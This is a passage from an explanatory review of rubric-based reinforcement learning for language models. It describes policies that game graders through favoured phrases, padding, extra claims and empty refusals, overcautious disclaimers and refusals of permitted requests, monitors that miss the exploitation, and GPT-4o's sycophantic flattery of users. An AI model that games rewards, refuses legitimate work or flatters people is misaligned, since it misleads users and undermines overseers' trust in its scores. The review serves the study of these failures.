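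However, the bonus was worth half of the clean score, far more than a typical rubric item, and it went to any answer with the feature, whether or not the rest was good. The experiment therefore shows what a policy does when a grader strongly prefers a feature, but not whether ordinary graders have such preferences or how strong they would be.

### Why some flaws take longer to find

Self-praise did the most damage on both tasks but took the longest to emerge. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a flaw sooner when the rewarded feature already appears in good answers. They tested this with the odds ratio in the table, which compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. In each task, the lower the ratio, the later the exploitation began.

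This fits how GRPO works. If polite closings tend to appear in good medical answers, rewarding those answers also makes the closings more common, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. If self-praise tends to appear in poor answers, training on the clean score makes it less common.

But six runs is a small sample, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how often a feature appears overall. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited preferences involved features too rare for the policy to discover in time. Rarity might also explain some of the late starts.

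A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier, though not always by much. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start from step 133 to step 70 for the preferred phrases in medicine, but only from step 316 to step 262 for the three-part format. The format also spread slowly after the policy found it, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence at every bonus size.

This is probably because the format was hard for the policy to produce. When explicitly asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the format correctly 66% of the time and the other three features at least 95% of the time. The size of the bonus may have mattered so little because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which partly cancels differences in bonus size.

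### Finding a flaw in the training logs

Developers of real systems do not have a clean score to compare with the training score. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether an AI agent could find the start of exploitation from the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics alone. The agent could count phrases, run analyses and choose which training steps to read. Its estimates differed from the reference steps by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. The largest error, 82 steps, was for the three-part format, which had spread so gradually that its starting point was uncertain.

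The agent was better at finding when something had changed than at identifying what had changed. For example, it labeled the run with the "feel free" preference as length inflation, even though it cited that phrase as evidence.

A simpler monitor read three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 training steps and judged each step separately. It flagged none of the three medical runs, even when shown the scores. A single medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, and the problem is visible only when nearly every answer ends that way.

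## Training experiments in which rubric items are met and the answer gets worse

A careful grader removes most false credit, but it can only apply the items in the rubric. A policy might meet more of those items and still write worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in their medical run with the strong training grader, GPT-OSS-120B.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

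The three frontier models on the reference panel compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. They preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they were not. Grading errors by GPT-OSS-120B cannot explain this reversal, because the panel still favored the trained policy when it applied the rubric itself.

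Without the rubric, the judges also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. These are the averages:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

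Over-crediting makes the decline in quality larger. In ratings of all four main runs, apparently by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak training grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one. On these figures, the better grader prevented more than half of the decline, though there was only one run for each combination of field and grader. Even in the science run with the strong grader, where quality fell least, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons.

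### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rest of the decline comes from rubrics that mostly reward answers for including things. They had a language model classify all 12,956 items in the rubrics for 500 prompts by type, then measured how often the answers satisfied each type before and after training.

| Type of item | Share of weight | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
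|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence items** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
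| **All absence items** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Almost all of the gain came from presence items, which carry 90.2% of the weight. A rise of 14.9 percentage points on those items adds about 13.4 points to a score out of 100. If the policy had failed every absence item, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

Parts of the classification are debatable. One example of a style item requires "clear, jargon-free language", which partly means leaving something out. But even if every style item counted as an absence item, absence items would carry only about a fifth of the weight.

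Including an absence item doesn't help much if its weight is small. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a small model on everyday chat with rubrics that included conciseness items. As the total score rose, the scores on those items fell steadily, and the model padded its answers with irrelevant or redundant content. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of whole-answer comparisons, peaked at 70.8% and averaged 67.4% over the last third of training, still above the untrained model's 61.8%.

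### Why faults are harder to list than contents

A rubric writer can turn each fact in a good reference answer into an item. For the ibuprofen question, the reference answer might contain a verdict, a mechanism, some warning signs and a referral, so the list is short and the writer can tell when it is complete. The writer has no similar source for the mistakes an answer could make. An answer might claim that taking ibuprofen with food removes the risk, recommend naproxen instead, tell the patient to stop taking warfarin, or put the verdict after a long history of blood thinners. The policy may not make some of these mistakes until training has changed it, long after the writer finished the rubric.

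A single item, "contains no false statements", could cover most of them, but it is much harder to grade than a presence item. The grader has to verify every claim in the answer instead of looking for one passage. Before training, the answers satisfied just 36.2% of the weight on items of this kind. Because a yes-or-no item penalizes only the first mistake, an answer that has already failed it loses nothing more by adding another doubtful claim, and the new claim might satisfy a presence item.

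Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the absence items from their rubrics did not change the trained policy's HealthBench score, which was 37.2% either way. They suggest that effective absence items are hard to generate because the writer has to anticipate a model's most common or serious mistakes. One of their published rubrics supports this. It is for a question about how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, and its "pitfall" item penalizes an answer for not mentioning the risks of overcorrection, so it works much like another presence item. The experiment could also have missed a benefit from absence items, because HealthBench gives most of its weight to presence items.

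Faults are easier to list after someone has seen bad answers. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model read answers of varying quality and write a checklist of the ways they could fail. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, policies trained on these checklists met every constraint 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for policies trained on checklists written from the prompt alone. *RubricCraft* (2026) similarly compares many attempts at a task, because a rubric that looks complete on its own may leave out an important difference between them.

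In *Rubricon* (2026), a model writes a deliberately weak answer that satisfies the rubric, and a reviewer who has not seen the rubric lists the answer's problems. The instructions for turning those problems into new rubric items include a warning that some may be specific to that one answer. A policy in training could satisfy the rubric with answers that have different problems.

### More claims and more errors

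Over the medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or from roughly 350 to 950 words. Clinicians who answered questions for *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, wrote an average of 94 words.

Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. Answers to hard questions tend to satisfy fewer items and contain more errors, so the researchers compared each answer only with answers to the same prompt at other points in training. Answers that satisfied more presence items tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence items satisfied (−0.01).

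The policy therefore seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. For example, an answer with one false claim out of 10 might become one with three out of 30. Whether that leaves the reader worse off depends on what the claims are. Eighteen more true claims about a drug could be useful, but one of the two new false claims could lead the reader to take a dangerous dose.

Length alone doesn't earn rubric points. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question usually scored higher because they covered more of the rubric. But one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's and scored about the same on average.

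A model can also cover more in its answers without learning anything new. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that two models scored higher when the prompt asked for a more detailed answer. Some of the gain from rubric training may likewise come from models giving more detail by default.

### How far to trust the rubric-free judges

No human experts compared the whole answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, so the result depends on the rubric-free judges. Their instructions set reasonable priorities for medical advice, but those priorities favor the untrained model's shorter answers. The judges had to count false claims and rank a long list with several mistakes below a short answer with none. The correctness scale also counts errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, regardless of how many other claims are correct.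 An answer that triples in length at a constant error rate will therefore usually lose points. The judges also rated conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score, which may have made them more sensitive to padding.

Other evidence, however, suggests that model judges usually rank longer medical answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an answer twice as long as another to the same question ranked about 1.3 places higher on one set of questions, and the effect was larger in a set of simulated conversations. The instructions may have cancelled this tendency or reversed it, and only a test with different instructions could show which.

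A rubric does not always make a judge more reliable. *C2* (2026) measured how often judges picked the better of two answers. One judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they distinguished the better answer, so some of this difference comes from the sorting. Still, a poor rubric can evidently mislead a judge that would have done better without one.

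The best support for the medical result comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used a different policy, training grader and pair of judges. Averaged over three training seeds, one rubric-free judge preferred the untrained model's answer in 65.7% of medical pairs and the other in 93.6%. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy gave a 10,900-character reply that failed both items physicians had written for the case. One item required that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

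This replication makes it less likely that the decline was an accident of a single training run. However, both studies took their medical rubrics from the same collection, RubricHub, so a peculiarity of that collection could have affected both. The decline also did not occur in every subject, since both judges preferred the trained policy in everyday dialogue, one of them only narrowly.

### Whether the missing absence items are the cause

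Mahmoud and colleagues did not train policies on rubrics with different balances of presence and absence items, and they describe their evidence as correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the items. In one of its experiments, which helps to separate the two explanations, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed.

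| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

The needless test did not lower the score because no rubric item prohibited it, which is the kind of omission Mahmoud and colleagues describe. Because the item scores were summed, the points for naming a relevant item more than made up for those lost for the missing advice. The same rubrics had both faults, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the decline during training.

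### A second test on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their analysis on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training. Absence items carry 22.5% of the weight in these rubrics, and presence items carry 76.1%. Rubric-free judges again rated the trained policy higher for completeness (+0.84) and lower for correctness (−0.42), conciseness (−1.38) and relevance (−0.27). The overall rating fell by 0.24, about a quarter of the earlier drop.

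Excluding ties, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts, while judges who didn't see it preferred the untrained model on 57%. On the original medical prompts, these figures were 86% and 82%.

Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That balance could explain why the two kinds of judgment agreed more often, on 58.5% of prompts instead of 27.8%. But it can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because those judges never saw the HealthBench rubrics and the policy never trained on them. A more likely reason is that answers to these prompts grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

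In the replication, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.2% to 30.8% even though the rubric-free judges rated its answers slightly worse overall, so a higher HealthBench score does not rule out this failure.

### Whether the successful studies would have noticed

Rubric training has also produced real gains. Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of reward on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Their rubric method scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for rewards from a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer and 23.9% for rewards from a judge that only rated the answer. The rubric method also beat simple ratings by up to a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. No rubric was needed at test time, so this gain is good evidence that the policy had become better at answering the questions.

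Neither test was likely to detect answers that met more rubric items but were worse overall. A multiple-choice test scores only the chosen option, so padding and extra false claims do not affect the score. The main judge on HealthBench was GPT-4o-mini, which had also supplied the training rewards and could repeat its own grading errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, which used the same training grader, the HealthBench score also rose, even though overall quality on their own prompts fell by 2.26 points.

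Gunjal and colleagues' policies did not necessarily get worse. Their best method used a single rating, which did less damage than a sum in the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The score on the held-out physician criteria fell to 36.7 with a single rating and to 26.0 with a sum. Those criteria come from HealthBench's own physician-consensus set, so a developer who reported them separately could have seen a decline that did not show in the overall score.

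A correction for length would help as well. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes one that HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark, introduced:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the original score between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, and $c$ is a small penalty per character. On HealthBench Hard, a harder version, KMed-31B ranked ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before the correction and behind both after it.

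Applying the formula to the average scores and lengths in Mahmoud and colleagues' replication gives a rough estimate of its effect. With the coefficient for HealthBench Professional ($2.94 \times 10^{-5}$), the policy's gain shrinks from 9.6 to about 5.6 percentage points. With the coefficient for HealthBench Hard ($7.84 \times 10^{-5}$), it becomes a loss of about 1.2 points. Both coefficients belong to other versions of the benchmark, so the calculation can't establish whether the policy improved, but it shows how much the result depends on the size of the length penalty.

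Viswanathan and colleagues used tests better suited to finding the problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on checklists for 130,000 real user instructions, then compared whole answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where the judge did not see a checklist. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 51.3% to 54.6%. It rose more after a correction for style, from 42.8% to 48.4%, so longer or more heavily formatted answers probably don't explain the gain. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 36.2% to 37.1%.

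Their method may also have left less room for exploitation. They used a single round of DPO, so training could not reinforce new behaviors that emerged during it, as GRPO would. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the requested answer instead of the answer itself, so they added to every checklist a maximum-weight item requiring a direct reply without excessive or off-topic information.

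Checklist training worked less well when it started from the base version of the model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The model's Arena-Hard win rate stayed almost unchanged, and its style-corrected rate fell from 24.1% to 21.6%. On AlpacaEval, both the raw and length-corrected rates rose slightly.

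## Rewards for caution: hedging, disclaimers and refusals

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy that improved most on rubric items that require a safety disclaimer. A policy can add a disclaimer to any answer, whether or not the reader needs one. Some kinds of caution help the reader more than others.

### Uncertainty, disclaimers and refusals

An answer to the question about ibuprofen and warfarin could be cautious in several ways:

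- **Calibrated uncertainty:** "The combination raises the risk of bleeding, but how much depends on your dose and your other conditions."
- **A boilerplate disclaimer:** "This information is not medical advice."
- **A refusal:** "I can't answer questions about medication."

A safety component that checks only for harmful content would give all of these the full score, since none of them tells the patient to do anything dangerous. But only the statement about bleeding helps the patient decide what to do. The disclaimer could be added to any medical answer, right or wrong, and the refusal withholds the warning the patient needed.

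A model is calibrated if its claims are right about as often as its wording suggests. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, and a fixed reward for hedging cannot train a model to be calibrated. If a rubric item adds one point for a caveat, the policy gains that point whether its claim has a 50% or a 99% chance of being right, so it scores highest by hedging every claim. If the item deducts a point instead, the policy scores highest by never hedging.

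A reward can encourage calibration if it depends on whether the claim was right. Suppose the model states its confidence $c$, and its reward is $1-(c-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a claim with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is:

$$1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

The expected score is highest when $c = p$. If the model is right 70% of the time on such questions, it scores 0.79 on average by stating 70% confidence, but only 0.70 by claiming certainty. However, the grader has to know the right answer, and developers often use rubrics because no simple answer key exists.

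### Early cases

Overcaution appeared in some of the first assistants trained on human preferences. In 2022, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described policies that gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. When a request was harmful, the people comparing answers had often preferred evasive replies, which a model can give to almost any request.

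Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, from later that year, replaced the human harmlessness comparisons with a model's judgments based on written principles. It aimed to train a model that explained its objections instead of evading the question. Shan and Shao recount that too much training led to boilerplate and overly harsh responses. The boilerplate included telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

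Shan and Shao use the term "criterion bleeding" for when a policy raises its score on one criterion by sacrificing another, such as by refusing valid requests to appear safer. They present this category as a synthesis of earlier work, not an established finding. Overcaution can also arise without a separate safety score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) list overcautious answers among the results of over-optimizing against a single learned reward model.

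OpenAI's *Rule-Based Rewards*, published in 2024, tried to control refusals more precisely. A language model checked each reply against short statements, such as whether it contained a brief apology or judgmental language. The method then added a weighted sum of the results to the reward model's score:

$$R = R_{\text{model}} + \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the result for statement $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The desired features depended on the request, so an apology could raise the reward for a refusal but lower it for an answer to a harmless question. This method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The checks could distinguish a polite refusal from a preachy one, but they assessed the form of a reply, not whether an expression of doubt was justified.

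### Adding and multiplying safety and helpfulness

A year later, OpenAI changed how it combined the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Under the earlier approach, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly chosen to comply or refuse. The new reward depends on what the final answer contains:

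$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1, covers both direct help with the task and indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative.

The invented scores below compare this product with a simple average.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Product |
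|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer to a harmless question | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Refusal with a brief explanation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Partial answer with a minor violation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Detailed dangerous answer | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A refusal earns more than half of the available reward under the average and a tenth under the product. In GRPO, the higher reward under the average adds no incentive to refuse if every answer in a group is fully safe. The average is then $(1+h)/2$, and GRPO's normalization produces the same advantages from it as from $h$ alone.

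The formulas train the policy differently only when the answers vary in safety. Under the average, the refusal scores higher than the partial answer, which scores the same as the dangerous one. Under the product, the dangerous answer scores zero and the partial answer scores higher than the refusal. Multiplying therefore penalizes severe violations more but can penalize minor ones less. Whether that is desirable depends on how much harm a minor violation could do.

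The product also gives both a completely useless refusal and a dangerous answer a score of zero. A group containing only those two kinds of answer would not train the policy to favor the refusal. Credit for indirect help largely avoids this problem, because a refusal that includes an explanation or an alternative scores above zero.

Neither formula directly penalizes an unnecessary disclaimer. If an answer is already fully safe, a disclaimer cannot raise $s$, and it lowers $h$ only if the helpfulness grader penalizes it. But if the safety score is below 1, a grader that mistakes cautious wording for safe content could reward the disclaimer. Many of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested made a similar mistake with apologies.

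### What safe-completion training achieved

Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for technical details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's older o3 model, which had learned to either comply or refuse, answered a neutral version in full and refused a more suspicious one that asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request was neutral. It directed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

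To test the method more broadly, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. For 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, three to five people reviewed each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
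|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when weighing safety and helpfulness together. In the controlled test, the share of answers they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

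Automatic graders found a similar pattern on about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests and slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. Safety improved on ambiguous requests and stayed about the same on the others, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity.

The scale probably inflates the helpfulness gain. A bare refusal scores 1, and a refusal that educates the user about safety scores 2, even if it gives no direct help. A policy could therefore gain a point by adding a standard safety lecture to its refusals. The human reviewers did not use this scale and still favored the new models, so the lecture cannot explain the whole improvement. However, reviewers may also like a polite explanation.

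This is good evidence that safe-completion training worked better than refusal training. It does not show that multiplying reward components works better than adding them, because Yuan and colleagues did not test a summed reward. They also changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning, and the new examples taught the model to choose among a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives.

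### Paying a model to refuse

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately used rewards that a policy could exploit. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward used the risk label for each request but ignored what the answer said about it:

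| Request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". The reward also deducted 0.01 per word and added 0.1 if the reply was longer than five words.

This reward always favors refusing ambiguous requests. It can also favor useless answers to harmless questions. A six-word remark that ignores the question scores 1.54 points, while a careful 100-word answer scores 0.60.

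Another reward gave credit for using words from a reference answer:

$$k = 3\sqrt{\text{share of the reference answer's words used}}$$

An answer containing a quarter of those words would gain 1.5 points. This reward also changed the scores for refusing and answering, then halved them before adding the keyword credit. For ambiguous requests, the score for refusing fell from +2.0 to −0.2 before halving, while the score for answering stayed at +0.5, so the reward no longer favored refusal.

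A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the trained policies' replies. It counted a reply as reward hacking if, for example, the policy refused unnecessarily or gave a generic answer. The table shows the percentage of the two smallest policies' replies that it counted as reward hacking.

| Policy size and type of request | Refusal or answer only | With keyword credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, clear requests | 42.6% | 25.5% |
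| 2 billion parameters, ambiguous requests added | 48.1% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, clear requests | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, ambiguous requests added | 39.3% | 19.9% |

The bonus for refusing ambiguous requests cannot explain the high refusal rates on clear requests, because those runs contained no ambiguous requests. The incentive to write short, empty answers is one possible cause, and keyword credit would have made such answers less rewarding.

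Adding ambiguous requests raised the rate for the smallest policy by 5.5 percentage points with the refusal bonus and by 5.1 without it, so most of the increase probably came from something other than the bonus, such as harder test questions. For the policy with 4 billion parameters, the increases were 6.1 and 3.3 points, so the bonus may have had a larger effect there.

The run with the smallest policy on clear requests comes close to a clear case of component exploitation. As the training score rose, the average rating from an independent judge model fell to 0.98 points below the starting model's on a 10-point scale. With keyword credit, the average ended 0.21 points above the starting model's. The judge's instructions described unnecessary refusals as a fault, so human ratings would make the case stronger.

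The problem also occurred in larger policies. When a 32-billion-parameter policy was trained with the simplest reward, the judge scored 54.9% of its replies below the starting model's. With keyword credit, the share was 26.4%, even though the average rating had risen.

Keyword credit could also encourage disclaimers. The reference responses to ambiguous requests gave an answer and then a brief safety note, so a policy could earn credit for repeating the note's usual wording. The judge had the same references and might not have penalized the repetition. Yao and colleagues did not report how often the policies added such notes.

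They then added a reward for naming things visible in the image and a penalty for words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents. Hacking rose by 2.2 to 3.4 points at all four model sizes. Checking words does not show that a reply uses the image. For example, "I cannot assist. The image contains knives" names an object without explaining why the request is dangerous.

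In a separate test with questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a model judge whether each reply reflected the image. When they added this judgment to the keyword reward, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The test did not involve safety, so the different task may explain some of the contrast with the word check.

In a more extreme test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, regardless of the request. The judge classified 48% to 53% of replies as hacking under GRPO and 67% to 68% under RLOO, a related method that does not divide rewards by their spread. The division may explain GRPO's lower rate, but many replies still got worse under GRPO.

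### Rewarding reasoning and answers separately

Another way to reduce unnecessary refusals is to train the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. The competing rewards are for the reasoning and the answer, rather than for safety and helpfulness.

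For harmful requests, the rewards were:

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min(m_{\text{reasoning}},\,0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - m_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $m$ is the highest harmfulness score that an automatic moderation system assigns to that part of the output. For harmless requests, the reward was the average of a general reward model's score and a judge's assessment of whether the model refused.

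Kim and Kumar added the two rewards for harmful requests and applied the total to the whole output. Answer safety soon leveled off near its maximum and, like any component whose scores stop varying, had little influence on GRPO's updates after that. The reasoning then became more harmful than necessary, and helpfulness on harmless requests fell.

They tried leaving out answers that already had the highest safety score, but the reasoning then became less harmful, contrary to the aim. Applying each reward only to its own part of the output worked better. GRPO calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, so reinforcing a safe answer did not affect the reward for the reasoning before it.

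Kim and Kumar tested safety against attacks designed to elicit harmful answers, and compliance on harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They combined the two rates with a quadratic mean:

$$Q = \sqrt{\frac{S^2 + C^2}{2}}$$

Here $S$ is the share of attacks the model resisted and $C$ is the share of harmless requests it did not refuse. The method scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 when the reward for harmful requests covered only the safety of the answer. Adding the reasoning reward without separating it gave 0.910. For each method, the researchers averaged the weights of four training runs to reduce the effect of chance.

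This measure is poorly suited to showing that refusals fell, because it favors uneven results. A model with perfect safety and 80% compliance would score 0.906, slightly more than one with 90% on both. A model that refused everything and resisted every attack would still score 0.71, whereas multiplying the two rates would give it zero. The higher combined score supports the method as a whole, but it does not show how much of the gain came from fewer unnecessary refusals.

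### Rules against hedging

A developer can also make a model too confident by penalizing caution. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a training stage in which the model compared its own answers using written rubrics. Some rules in the rubrics discouraged self-assessment, explicit disclaimers and hedging, because such phrases often add no information. The rubrics also favored direct, decisive answers.

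The report acknowledges that these rules may favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, and that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty, but it does not measure this possible side effect. A rule that treats "I might be wrong" as empty wording penalizes the phrase equally whether the model is guessing or almost certainly right. Many reward models already give higher scores to confident wording, so such a rule could strengthen a preference found elsewhere in the reward.

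A narrower rule would do less damage. *CARE* (2026), a method for revising rubrics during training, instructs the model that writes them to avoid vague items such as "avoids unnecessary disclaimers". It suggests replacing them with an item against unsolicited moral disclaimers unrelated to the task, such as human rights warnings and safety caveats. A grader could apply that item without penalizing a relevant statement of doubt, but it would still have to decide which caveats are related to the task.

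*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) asks a model to write rubric items from several perspectives. Under its instructions for the user's perspective, excessive hedging is a fault, but confident nonsense ranks below an honest "I'm not sure." This distinction is closer to what readers need, but a grader that cannot recognize nonsense may judge the answer by how confident it sounds.

### Whether training changes hedging itself

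There is little direct evidence about hedging. The experiments above measured safety, refusals or overall helpfulness, so their main results do not show how often a policy qualified its claims, or whether it qualified the doubtful ones. The judge instructions in Kim and Kumar's study treat hedging as a mild form of refusal, which would discourage both justified and unjustified hedging.

HealthBench contains some of the material needed for a better test. About a fifth of its conversations are about responding under uncertainty. Physicians sorted these into cases where more information could reduce the uncertainty, cases where it could not, and cases with no real uncertainty. Asking a question may be the best response when a patient has left out an important symptom, but a plain answer is better when the facts are clear.

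*RubricsTree* (2026) used HealthBench conversations with criteria that physicians had agreed on to train and evaluate policies for giving health advice. These criteria include responding appropriately under uncertainty, referring emergencies and avoiding unsafe advice, so a policy could raise its total score by improving on emergencies while its hedging got worse. Similarly, the large decline on physician-written criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a decline in a total score, which does not show whether the policy became too cautious or too confident.

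Disclaimers did not identify less accurate answers in an analysis by Mahmoud and colleagues, which compared answers to the same HealthBench prompts at 11 points in training. Answers that satisfied more disclaimer items contained slightly more claims (a correlation of 0.13) and slightly more false claims (0.06), but the share of claims that were false hardly differed (0.02). This is only rough, indirect evidence, because an item about advising the patient to see a doctor counts as a disclaimer even though it doesn't indicate how certain the answer is.

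A direct test would compare how often the policy hedged true and false claims before and after training. Suppose a model initially hedges 60% of its false claims and 20% of its true ones. If training raised those figures to 90% and 85%, the model would sound more cautious, but its hedges would be much less useful for deciding which claims to doubt.

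## Evidence from deployed systems and from their users

Companies that run chatbots rarely publish their reward formulas or training curves. Outsiders usually see only a change in how a product behaves, sometimes followed by the company's explanation. Some of these explanations identify a cause much better than others.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic, in that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

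OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

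Adding a reward signal can weaken an existing one even if nobody lowers the existing one's weight. Under Ichihara and colleagues' formula, a new signal that is uncorrelated with the others increases the spread of the total reward, which reduces the others' influence. If the only signal has a standard deviation of 1 and a developer adds an uncorrelated one with a standard deviation of 0.75, the old signal's correlation with the total falls from 1 to 0.8, and the new signal's is 0.6. OpenAI's account omits the weights and the formula, so this is only one way the weakening could have happened.

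The account also doesn't isolate the thumbs ratings as the cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, may have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings, which it would have needed to do to measure their effect. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which fits the ratings explanation but adds no evidence for it.

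Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

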